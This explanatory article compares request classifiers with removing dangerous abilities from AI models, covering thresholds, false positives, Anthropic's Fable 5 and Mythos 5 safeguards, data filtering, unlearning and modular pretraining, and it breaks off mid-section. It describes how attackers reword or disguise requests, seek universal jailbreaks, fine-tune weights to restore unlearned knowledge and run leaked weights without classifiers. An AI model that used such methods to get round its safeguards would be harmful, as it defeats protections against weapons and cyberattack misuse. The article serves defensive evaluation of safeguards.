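# Request classifiers as an alternative to removing AI capabilities, and how well they withstand rewording

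## What is a targeted request classifier?

A request classifier is an automated system that runs alongside an AI model and checks whether a request, or the conversation around it, falls in a restricted class, such as help with breaking into computers. If it does, the system blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. Developers use these classifiers when a model has an ability that most people want for good reasons but a few could use to do serious damage.

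Two products that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 illustrate the idea. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a footnote to the launch announcement that the safeguards "are what distinguish the two models" and are the reason for the two names. These safeguards are mainly classifiers, and they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting one model's answers to train a competitor). If someone asks Fable 5 to tidy a spreadsheet, they get what a Mythos user would get, but if they ask it to attack a server, the reply comes from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such hand-off.

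Anthropic kept this arrangement in version 5.2 of both models, released on 9 November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations that want Mythos can apply through verification programmes. This is vetted access, in which the developer blocks fewer requests from people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

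Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are targeted in that they cover a written list of activities. Anthropic leaves some closely related activities off the list, including cheating in video games, automated ticket buying and fraud that involves no hacking. A developer can also remove one classifier and keep the others. At launch, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones.

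### One request, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks Fable 5 what a raised potassium level in a blood test might mean. The classifier computes a score *s* from the text, here between 0 and 1. The more the exchange resembles the restricted class, the higher the score. The system flags the exchange if *s* is greater than a threshold *t*, which the developer chose in advance.

Below the threshold, the main model answers and the nurse never notices the classifier. Above it, the developer can have the system refuse the request or hand it to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. Fable 5 uses fallback and tells the user so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the weaker model, Opus 4.8, lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests, which makes fallback tolerable from a safety point of view. A nurse whose question triggers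 the classifier by mistake still gets a competent reply.

Scoring can continue while the model writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to rescore the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut it off once the score passed the threshold. The classifier can therefore block an answer to an innocent-looking question if the answer moves into content it targets.

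The classifier is usually a language model too, though a smaller one. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Researchers call a language model used this way a guard model, and developers often release guard models openly. A school that runs a homework assistant could download one and set it to block violent stories.

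### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags. The nurse's question would likely have been a false positive in the summer of 2026, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A false negative is a restricted request that the classifier misses, as when a spam filter lets an advertisement for garden furniture into the inbox.

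Many requests are hard to sort this way because the knowledge they ask for is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask about those components in the same words.

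The five requests to a cybersecurity classifier and their scores are invented to illustrate how the classifier's errors depend on its threshold. The column on what counts as restricted follows the categories Anthropic published for Fable 5.

| Request | Restricted? | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | No | 0.05 | Answered | Answered | Answered |
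| Find the bug that crashes this login page | No | 0.35 | Answered | Answered | False positive |
| Write a staff quiz on dangerous email attachments | No | 0.62 | Answered | False positive | False positive |
| Turn this server flaw into a working exploit | Yes | 0.55 | False negative | Flagged | Flagged |
| Write ransomware | Yes | 0.95 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

No threshold classifies all five requests correctly, because the quiz scores higher than the exploit, so any threshold low enough to block the exploit also blocks the quiz. A threshold of 0.8 blocks no permitted requests but misses the exploit, while 0.5 catches every restricted request but also blocks the quiz.

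The lowest threshold blocks the login-page bug and catches nothing new among the original requests, but it can catch a reworded harmful request. If somebody asks for the same exploit in different words and the new wording scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.3 blocks it and a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Developers call the extra band a safety margin. They deliberately block the requests in this range, which are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users.

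Decision theory gives a rule for setting the threshold. Suppose the score were a true probability *p* that the request is restricted, and let *M* be the harm from a miss and *B* the harm from a wrongful block. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which puts the threshold at *B* / (*B* + *M*). If one miss is as bad as 99 wrongful blocks, the threshold is 0.01. That is why a developer worried about catastrophe will block requests that are almost certainly fine. However, nobody knows *M* for a biological weapon, and real scores are seldom true probabilities. One practical substitute is to start from the number of blocks that users will tolerate. In several of the experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations,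 and then measured how well it withstood attack.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that separates the two groups better, for example by scoring the quiz at 0.2 and the exploit at 0.9. Anthropic attempted this for biology in August 2026. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution (the written rules on what is restricted and what is allowed), produced new training examples from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic also reported that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate, so it is hard to judge how much better the classifier catches such content.

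Neither error count includes legitimate requests that the developer's rules prohibit. For example, a professional who tests a client's network with permission may need a working exploit, but Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block that request regardless of who sends it. Because the block follows the developer's rules, it does not count as a false positive. A classifier with very few false positives can therefore still block many legitimate users in a dual-use field.

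### Classifiers, trained refusals and later monitoring

A model can also refuse requests itself, because developers reward it during training for declining certain kinds of help. That behavior is part of the model, whereas a classifier is separate. Anthropic could therefore retrain its biology classifier in August without retraining Fable 5, and it can exempt chosen users from a classifier while everyone else keeps it. Developers can't switch off a trained refusal for chosen users in this way, and it has no threshold for them to adjust.

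The two also fail in different ways. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets restricted output past a model's safeguards. For example, a customer might find a phrasing that makes a supermarket's recipe assistant write film reviews, even though it is supposed to talk only about food. Sharma and colleagues tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers added refused over 95%. The 14% is a refusal rate for jailbreaks, which are designed to defeat trained refusals, and not for plain harmful requests. The comparison shows how much a second, separate check can add once somebody has found a way around the first.

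Monitoring after the fact is slower than live classification but more thorough. A live classifier must decide before the user tires of waiting, and must use little enough computation to run on all traffic. In its safeguards plan for dangerous-weapons risks, Anthropic pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks later. Monitoring can also cover many conversations at once. One method Anthropic uses is to summarize each interaction and then analyse the summaries together, which can expose a campaign whose individual messages all look ordinary. The company keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to make this possible. Monitoring cannot take back an answer, but it can lead to an account being closed or supply examples for the next version of the classifier.

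### Three meanings of "rewording"

A classifier scores text, and people can word the same request in many ways. Researchers call it a label flip when rewording a request changes the classifier's verdict but not the request's meaning. How often flips happen and how much they matter depend on the kind of rewording.

Innocent paraphrase is the everyday kind, in which users word similar questions differently without thinking about the classifier. For example, one nurse might ask what high potassium means, while another writes that a patient's K came back at 5.9 and asks whether to worry. If the first gets Fable 5 and the second gets the fallback model, they receive different service only because of how they phrased their questions.

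Translation changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning. The nurse may ask in Portuguese, or write half the message in English and half in Tagalog. A classifier trained on fewer examples in one language than in another may well score the same question differently in each, again without anyone intending it.

Deliberate disguise is different because the writer knows the request is restricted and words it to hide that. Sometimes only the stated purpose is false. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can present dangerous biological work as ordinary research. The text then gives a classifier little evidence of intent, because an honest researcher might have sent the same request. This is one of the stronger arguments for vetted access, which involves checking the person as well as the text.

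Sharma and colleagues prepared their classifiers for all three by making paraphrased, translated and jailbroken versions of each training example, so that the classifiers would learn to give every version the same label. The three should be measured separately, however. Paraphrase and translation should be measured by an average, the share of ordinary people's phrasings that the classifier mislabels. Disguise needs a measure closer to the worst case, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If 1% of rewordings got past the classifier and each attempt were independent, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and later monitoring ought to notice a run of 99 blocked requests. Even so, a miss rate that seems negligible for ordinary users can be poor protection against a patient attacker.

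The worst outcome of disguise is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most restricted requests in a domain and so leaves the attacker with an effectively unguarded model. In the supermarket example, it would be one phrasing that got the recipe assistant to write film reviews, plan holidays and fill in tax forms. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on this type because an amateur building a weapon would need a model's help with nearly all of the project's many steps. The help would have to be detailed, and it would have to be reliable because an amateur cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one. Unlike a trick that works on one question in ten, which meets none of these needs, a universal jailbreak could meet all of them.

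### When guarding does the work of removing

The alternative to classifiers is capability removal, which means making the model itself less able at the task, for example by filtering its training data. In ordinary use, the two approaches can look the same from outside. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking, with the classifiers set to block rather than fall back, the model made no progress on any task. A model that had never learned to hack would have scored the same. But nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers, and the model still had the ability to hack, as Mythos 5 users could confirm.

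Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims instead to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Developers, and anyone else deciding whether a guarded model is safe to release, therefore need to know when guarding an ability is as effective as removing it. That depends on how often the guard hinders harmless users, whether its decisions stay the same when a request is reworded, and how much of the ability a determined person can recover, and with how much effort, before somebody notices.

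## Why not remove the dangerous ability from the model instead?

If a model cannot write a working exploit, no classifier is needed to block requests for one, and rewording the request will not help an attacker. But a language model does not store its abilities as separate items that a developer could delete one by one. For example, the same network holds knowledge of how viruses spread and of how vaccines work.

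Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability at several points, because models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In later training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and has it practise tasks such as programming. The developer can filter the subject out of the pretraining text, leave it out of later training, try to erase it from the finished model, or arrange pretraining so that the knowledge is stored in a part of the network that can be removed.

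### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct method is to delete dangerous documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and searched the training text for them. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, and the rest could go to a small text classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents needed only the word search, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of pretraining documents.

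They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on filtered and unfiltered text, and compared them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the ones trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

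The researchers also tested whether someone who has the model could restore the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models (trained them further on a narrow set of text) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a high barrier in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a person able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make and covered only a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

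A data filter is itself a classifier, so, like a request classifier, it misses some hazardous material and flags some harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Removing the harmless ones means the model learns a little less about neighbouring subjects, and the developer may not find out what is missing until after an expensive training run.

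Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces this waste. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention *E. coli* once, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

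In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slowed medical learning so much that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on questions from two medical exams, and its explanation of a red eye listed a red eye among the causes. It did slightly worse in biology and about as well in other subjects.

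Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments. But the results may not carry over from medicine to hacking. Medicine is a body of facts found mostly in recognisable medical text, while hacking depends much more on general programming skill, and deleting every document that teaches programming would ruin a coding model.

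### Leaving a subject out of later training

Filtering pretraining data requires training the model again from the beginning. Keeping the existing base model and leaving dangerous tasks out of its later training is cheaper, and developers have tried this on large commercial models.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the file of learned parameters) and run it. It has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained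 with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

The comparison is useful because the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed in whether Moonshot had made the cuts. The cuts had a real effect, doubling the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or about a sixth. The released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

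Moonshot's stated aim, however, was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version fell below it.

Anthropic had tried something similar in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities," the company wrote of the model's cyber skills, in a post quoted by ITPro. Opus 4.7 was less capable at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but it is hard to attribute this to the training experiment, because Opus 4.7 was also worse at programming in general, which would probably have made it a weaker hacker anyway. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives scores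 of 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives clearer evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any skill it has at them probably came from general improvement. Anthropic tested the model with its safeguards turned off and compared it with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5.

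| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that gave a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
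| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for unknown flaws in open-source software and tries to exploit them. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, and ExploitBench starts from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a longer operation against a simulated network.

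Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. This is close to what defenders would want, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. The two are different models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the choice of training tasks. But general weakness probably does not explain all of it, since Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on many tests outside cybersecurity.

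Opus 4.8 completed 2 exploits on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's next Opus model completed 99 without deliberate cyber training. Leaving a subject out of later training may slow the growth of an ability, but it did not prevent a very large increase here. Knowing how a program works is part of knowing how to break it.

### Unlearning after training

In unlearning, the developer takes a finished model, collects one set of text to forget and another to keep, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first and normally on the second. A common method, known as RMU, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random pattern whenever it processes text from the forget set. Unlearning takes very little compute compared with a new pretraining run, and the result can look convincing because the model gives poor answers to questions about the forbidden subject.

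A model that answers poorly after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a way to tell the difference. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on half of them, and then test it on the other half. For example, the set might contain the capitals of Europe, and the retraining might cover France and Spain. If the model can then name the capital of Norway again, that fact must still have been in the weights, because the retraining never mentioned it. When Deeb and Roger ran this kind of test in 2024, leading unlearning methods allowed recovery of more than 88%.

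Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced K-FADE and compared it with two older methods on a model with about 7 billion parameters. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, nearly all the model's performance on hazardous biology questions had returned. K-FADE held up best when the fine-tuning text was general Wikipedia material, but none of the methods withstood fine-tuning on related biology. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which ten unrelated examples restored most of an unlearned model's hazardous abilities. They concluded that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does.

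Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the test. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token filtering as to undo the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents in *Deep Ignorance*, but found a tenfold advantage. The two teams used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery. Rathi and Radford measured how much text a model needed before it could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model could, whereas O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions. A ratio from one study may therefore not carry over to another model or subject.

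These recovery attacks require changing the model's weights, which ordinary users of a hosted chatbot cannot do. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the developer can reapply the unlearning afterwards, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that this would take little compute. Unlearning is therefore more dependable on a hosted model than on a published one. Developers that publish their models also have fewer alternatives to unlearning, because they cannot put a classifier in front of the model as a host can.

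### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

In ordinary training, every document can adjust every part of the network, which is why its knowledge is so hard to pick apart later. Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, changed this from the start. They reserved a small part of each layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove, and then treated the training text in one of three ways:

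- A document labelled as dangerous could adjust only the reserved part.
- For a document labelled as safe, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- An unlabelled document could adjust everything.

At the end, they set the reserved part to zero.

One test of the method used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Restoring the model's biology knowledge to normal then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. It took 325 steps when biology articles were filtered out of the training data, and 350 when medicine, chemistry and environmental science were filtered out too. The new method kept some of the knowledge from neighbouring subjects that the stricter filter removed, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

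Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates mislabelled text. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This was because once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusted that part too. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

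*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its model has a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. An operator could switch on the virology module for a hospital and leave it off for everyone else. A developer who wanted the same choice from data filtering would have to train a separate model for every combination of subjects.

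They measured what was left of an ability with a compute ratio. Take an ordinary model trained on everything, and find the point in its training at which it predicted text on the subject exactly as well as the altered model does now. Then

compute ratio = training the ordinary model had received by that point ÷ its full training.

A ratio of 1 means that the alteration removed nothing, and 0 means that it removed everything. With only half the training text labelled, the modular model had an average ratio of 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The ratio for filtering was higher, at 0.85, because the unlabelled dangerous text remained in ordinary training.

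A ratio of 0.60 still seems high for an ability that is supposed to be missing. This may be partly because predicting a virology paper also requires knowing grammar and common words, which the model learns elsewhere. The researchers suspect that this effect shrinks in larger models, and in fully labelled tests up to 5 billion parameters, removal did become more effective as models grew.

Nobody knows yet whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained network into a usable assistant. Roland and colleagues did not test this. The gap is important because the results for Opus 5 suggest that training on ordinary programming can build hacking skill the developer never meant to teach.

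### Published and stolen weights

A classifier protects a model only while the developer is running both. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier, and the developer cannot recall the file. This is the best argument for removal. Moonshot can screen requests to its own app, but not requests to a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a stranger's server. An ability removed before release would be missing from that copy too, at least until the stranger trained it further.

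The argument has become more urgent as open models have improved. NIST, the American standards agency, tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found it stronger at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in that area as of June 2026. K3.1 Pro then scored far higher than K3 on Moonshot's test, even with the cuts.

Closed models face a milder version of the problem, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers to reduce chemical and biological risk, and it lists protection against weight theft among the accompanying measures.

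Removal can also fail after the model is published. Someone with the weights of K3.1 Pro and a supply of hacking tasks could try to train the missing skill back in. The filtering experiments suggest that this takes considerable effort when the model never had the knowledge. Those results apply less to K3.1 Pro, which already solves 81% of the tasks and may need only a little practice to improve.

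### What wording cannot retrieve, and what documents can

A jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it already has, so it cannot work if the ability is absent. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge. Their filtered models resisted these prompts well, particularly when the models could not compare answer options. The results were less clear on the multiple-choice version, where a series of worked examples helped the models somewhat, perhaps because they could guess from patterns in the options.

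A user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Removing facts from the weights leaves a model able to read and reason about new ones, which is a serious limitation now that models routinely search the web and read long files.

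O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the loss may be small, since anyone who can give the model a document can read it themselves. This is persuasive when someone needs one fact from an abstract, but less so when a beginner has a folder of technical papers and may need the model to combine them, explain them and identify when something has gone wrong.

Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training, did better here. The developer trains the model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, whether the text comes from the model's memory or from the user. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted the questions even when given the abstract. But when the researchers combined the abstracts with fine-tuning, all the defences failed.

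A request classifier reads the whole exchange, so it can catch dangerous knowledge whether it comes from the model or from a document the user supplies. On a hosted model, this addresses one of the main weaknesses of removal, but the classifier is itself vulnerable to rewording.

### Who loses when an ability disappears

Removing an ability from a model takes it away from every user. If a developer took out all knowledge of dangerous pathogens, a terrorist would lose some help, but so would a doctor treating an outbreak. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because a company that wants to repair its software needs to know how an attacker would break in. With a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, the developer can keep the ability in the model and exempt vetted users from the blocking.

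The modular methods partly address this objection. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a developer could train one model without the dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect it to a restricted library of documents. The ability to use supplied text is a weakness in an open model, but it is useful here. Both approaches still require deciding whom to trust, as do exemptions from a classifier.

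Removal methods also depend on separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in relatively few documents, and less well for tendencies such as writing abusive text. If so, filtering is promising for details of a rare pathogen but seems poorly suited to exploit writing, because much of that is ordinary programming put to another use.

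Removing knowledge from a model might also lead it to give unfounded answers instead of declining. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models told a user that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, which could frighten someone needlessly. The researchers were able to train such a model to decline medical questions, and the token-filtered version learned this better than an unfiltered one. The document-filtered version learned it badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

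Even the token-filtered model had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A model can easily refuse all questions about a subject removed from its training data, but a developer who wants it to discuss flu vaccines and decline questions about making flu more contagious needs a finer distinction. A model trained on the subject, paired with a classifier trained on written rules, is better suited to making that distinction.

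### How quickly each can change

A developer can lower or raise a classifier's threshold in an afternoon. Retraining the classifier takes longer, but Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier came only two months after launch. If the new version turns out worse, the company can bring back the old one.

Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are much harder to correct. If the filter removed too much, the developer can teach the model some of the missing material later, though this may work less well than including it from the start. If the filter missed something dangerous, the developer has to retrain the model or try unlearning, which has a poor record. The developer must also predict which knowledge will matter when the model is in use, perhaps a year later.

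Attackers can also move quickly. Someone who finds a new way past a classifier can use it immediately, while the developer has to notice before responding. A model that lacks the ability gives the developer more time, because rewording a request cannot supply the missing ability. The choice depends partly on whether it would be worse to block a useful subject for months or to expose a dangerous one for the hours or days before a repair.

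### Using both

Most developers use both approaches. According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier laboratories already do some basic filtering of their training data for safety, and those that host their models can add refusals and classifiers afterwards. Shilov and colleagues also present deletion as one layer among several. Combining layers helps because they fail in different circumstances. Filtering keeps working after the weights leak, and a classifier can react to a document that a user pastes in.

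Anthropic combined the two approaches in its recent Opus models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company tried to reduce the model's cyber abilities during training, then added new blocks on the use of those that remained. Anthropic wanted to test the blocks on a less capable model before releasing anything like Mythos more widely.

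Opus 5 combines weaker exploit skills with a more permissive classifier. It has nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone may ask it to look for flaws in source code. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic said it made the change to help programmers write safer code. It is also easier to allow the search for flaws when the model is less able to turn them into attacks, although its 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench are good reason to keep the other blocks.

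As with Fable 5, blocked requests in Anthropic's own apps go to Opus 4.8, which completed only two exploits on the same test.

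## How is the line drawn between allowed and blocked requests?

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability in its model has to write down which uses of it the classifier should block. Anthropic writes these rules in the classifier's constitution and has other language models turn them into labelled examples. The classifier learns from these examples to tell allowed requests from blocked ones.

### From written rules to training examples

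Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025. Their sample constitution for chemical weapons restricts activities such as acquiring, purifying and mass-producing controlled chemicals. It also lists what is allowed, including explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. A classifier trained only on weapons questions could easily learn to treat chemistry itself as a warning sign, and the researchers call the allowed categories essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

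The supermarket's recipe assistant, which is supposed to talk only about food, might have a constitution that restricts film reviews but allows suggestions for film-night snacks. The developer gives these rules to a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist but not to refuse, and has it write many requests under each rule. The same model then writes both acceptable and unacceptable answers. A separate model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled as a film review would be an incorrect training example for the classifier.

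Next, the developer varies the examples. "Is this three-hour film worth seeing?" might become one blunt sentence, a rambling paragraph and a question in Portuguese, all labeled "restricted". Sharma and colleagues also combined several changes in one example and had a model invent new attacks. They added ordinary harmless requests from contractors and fine-tuned a language model on the full set. Classifiers trained on more data, and on more kinds of variation, generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives.

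The most useful examples lie close to the line. "Which snacks will last through a three-hour film?" shares most of its words with the request for a review but belongs on the other side of the line. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released multilingual guard model whose method centers on such pairs. The model's constitution lists the legitimate contexts to protect in each harmful area, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. The developers divide each area into narrow subcategories, then generate harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

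Anthropic still builds classifiers in a similar way. For the cyber classifier on Claude Opus 5, it started with exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then used automated attackers to generate new examples over repeated rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because these could enable widespread abuse.

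### Setting the threshold

The trained classifier produces scores, and the developer still has to choose where to cut them off. Sharma and colleagues had two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, so they tried many pairs of thresholds. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer WildChat conversations
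- at most 5% on single WildChat requests
- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

These limits are a judgement about how much inconvenience users will accept, and a different developer could reasonably choose others. The researchers set them after a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, they greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. That version covered the same subjects and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

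The team changed several things at once, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the longer list of allowed content. The new system also stopped more of the recorded attacks on the prototype, so the team had not reduced refusals simply by loosening the threshold. But nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new system.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories.

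| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
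| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

The categories depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Ransomware is very useful to criminals and of little use to anyone else. Penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's network to find its weak points, is routine security work but uses the same methods as a real intrusion. Some prohibited activities also have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because it is common in real attacks and can do great harm.

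For an ordinary Fable 5 user, requests in either of the first two categories are blocked. The distinction matters for exemptions. In describing Opus 5, Anthropic counts high-risk dual use as harmful only "at general access", so a vetted penetration tester may get help that the public can't.

The categories also require the classifier to distinguish between tasks that involve the same material. Working out what a piece of malware does is benign, but debugging it to make it work better is prohibited. An analyst and a criminal could paste in the same file, so a classifier that considered only the file would get one of them wrong. The wording of the request, such as "explain this" or "fix this", helps distinguish the two tasks.

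### Flaws that other models could find

Anthropic classified finding a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk if they could not.

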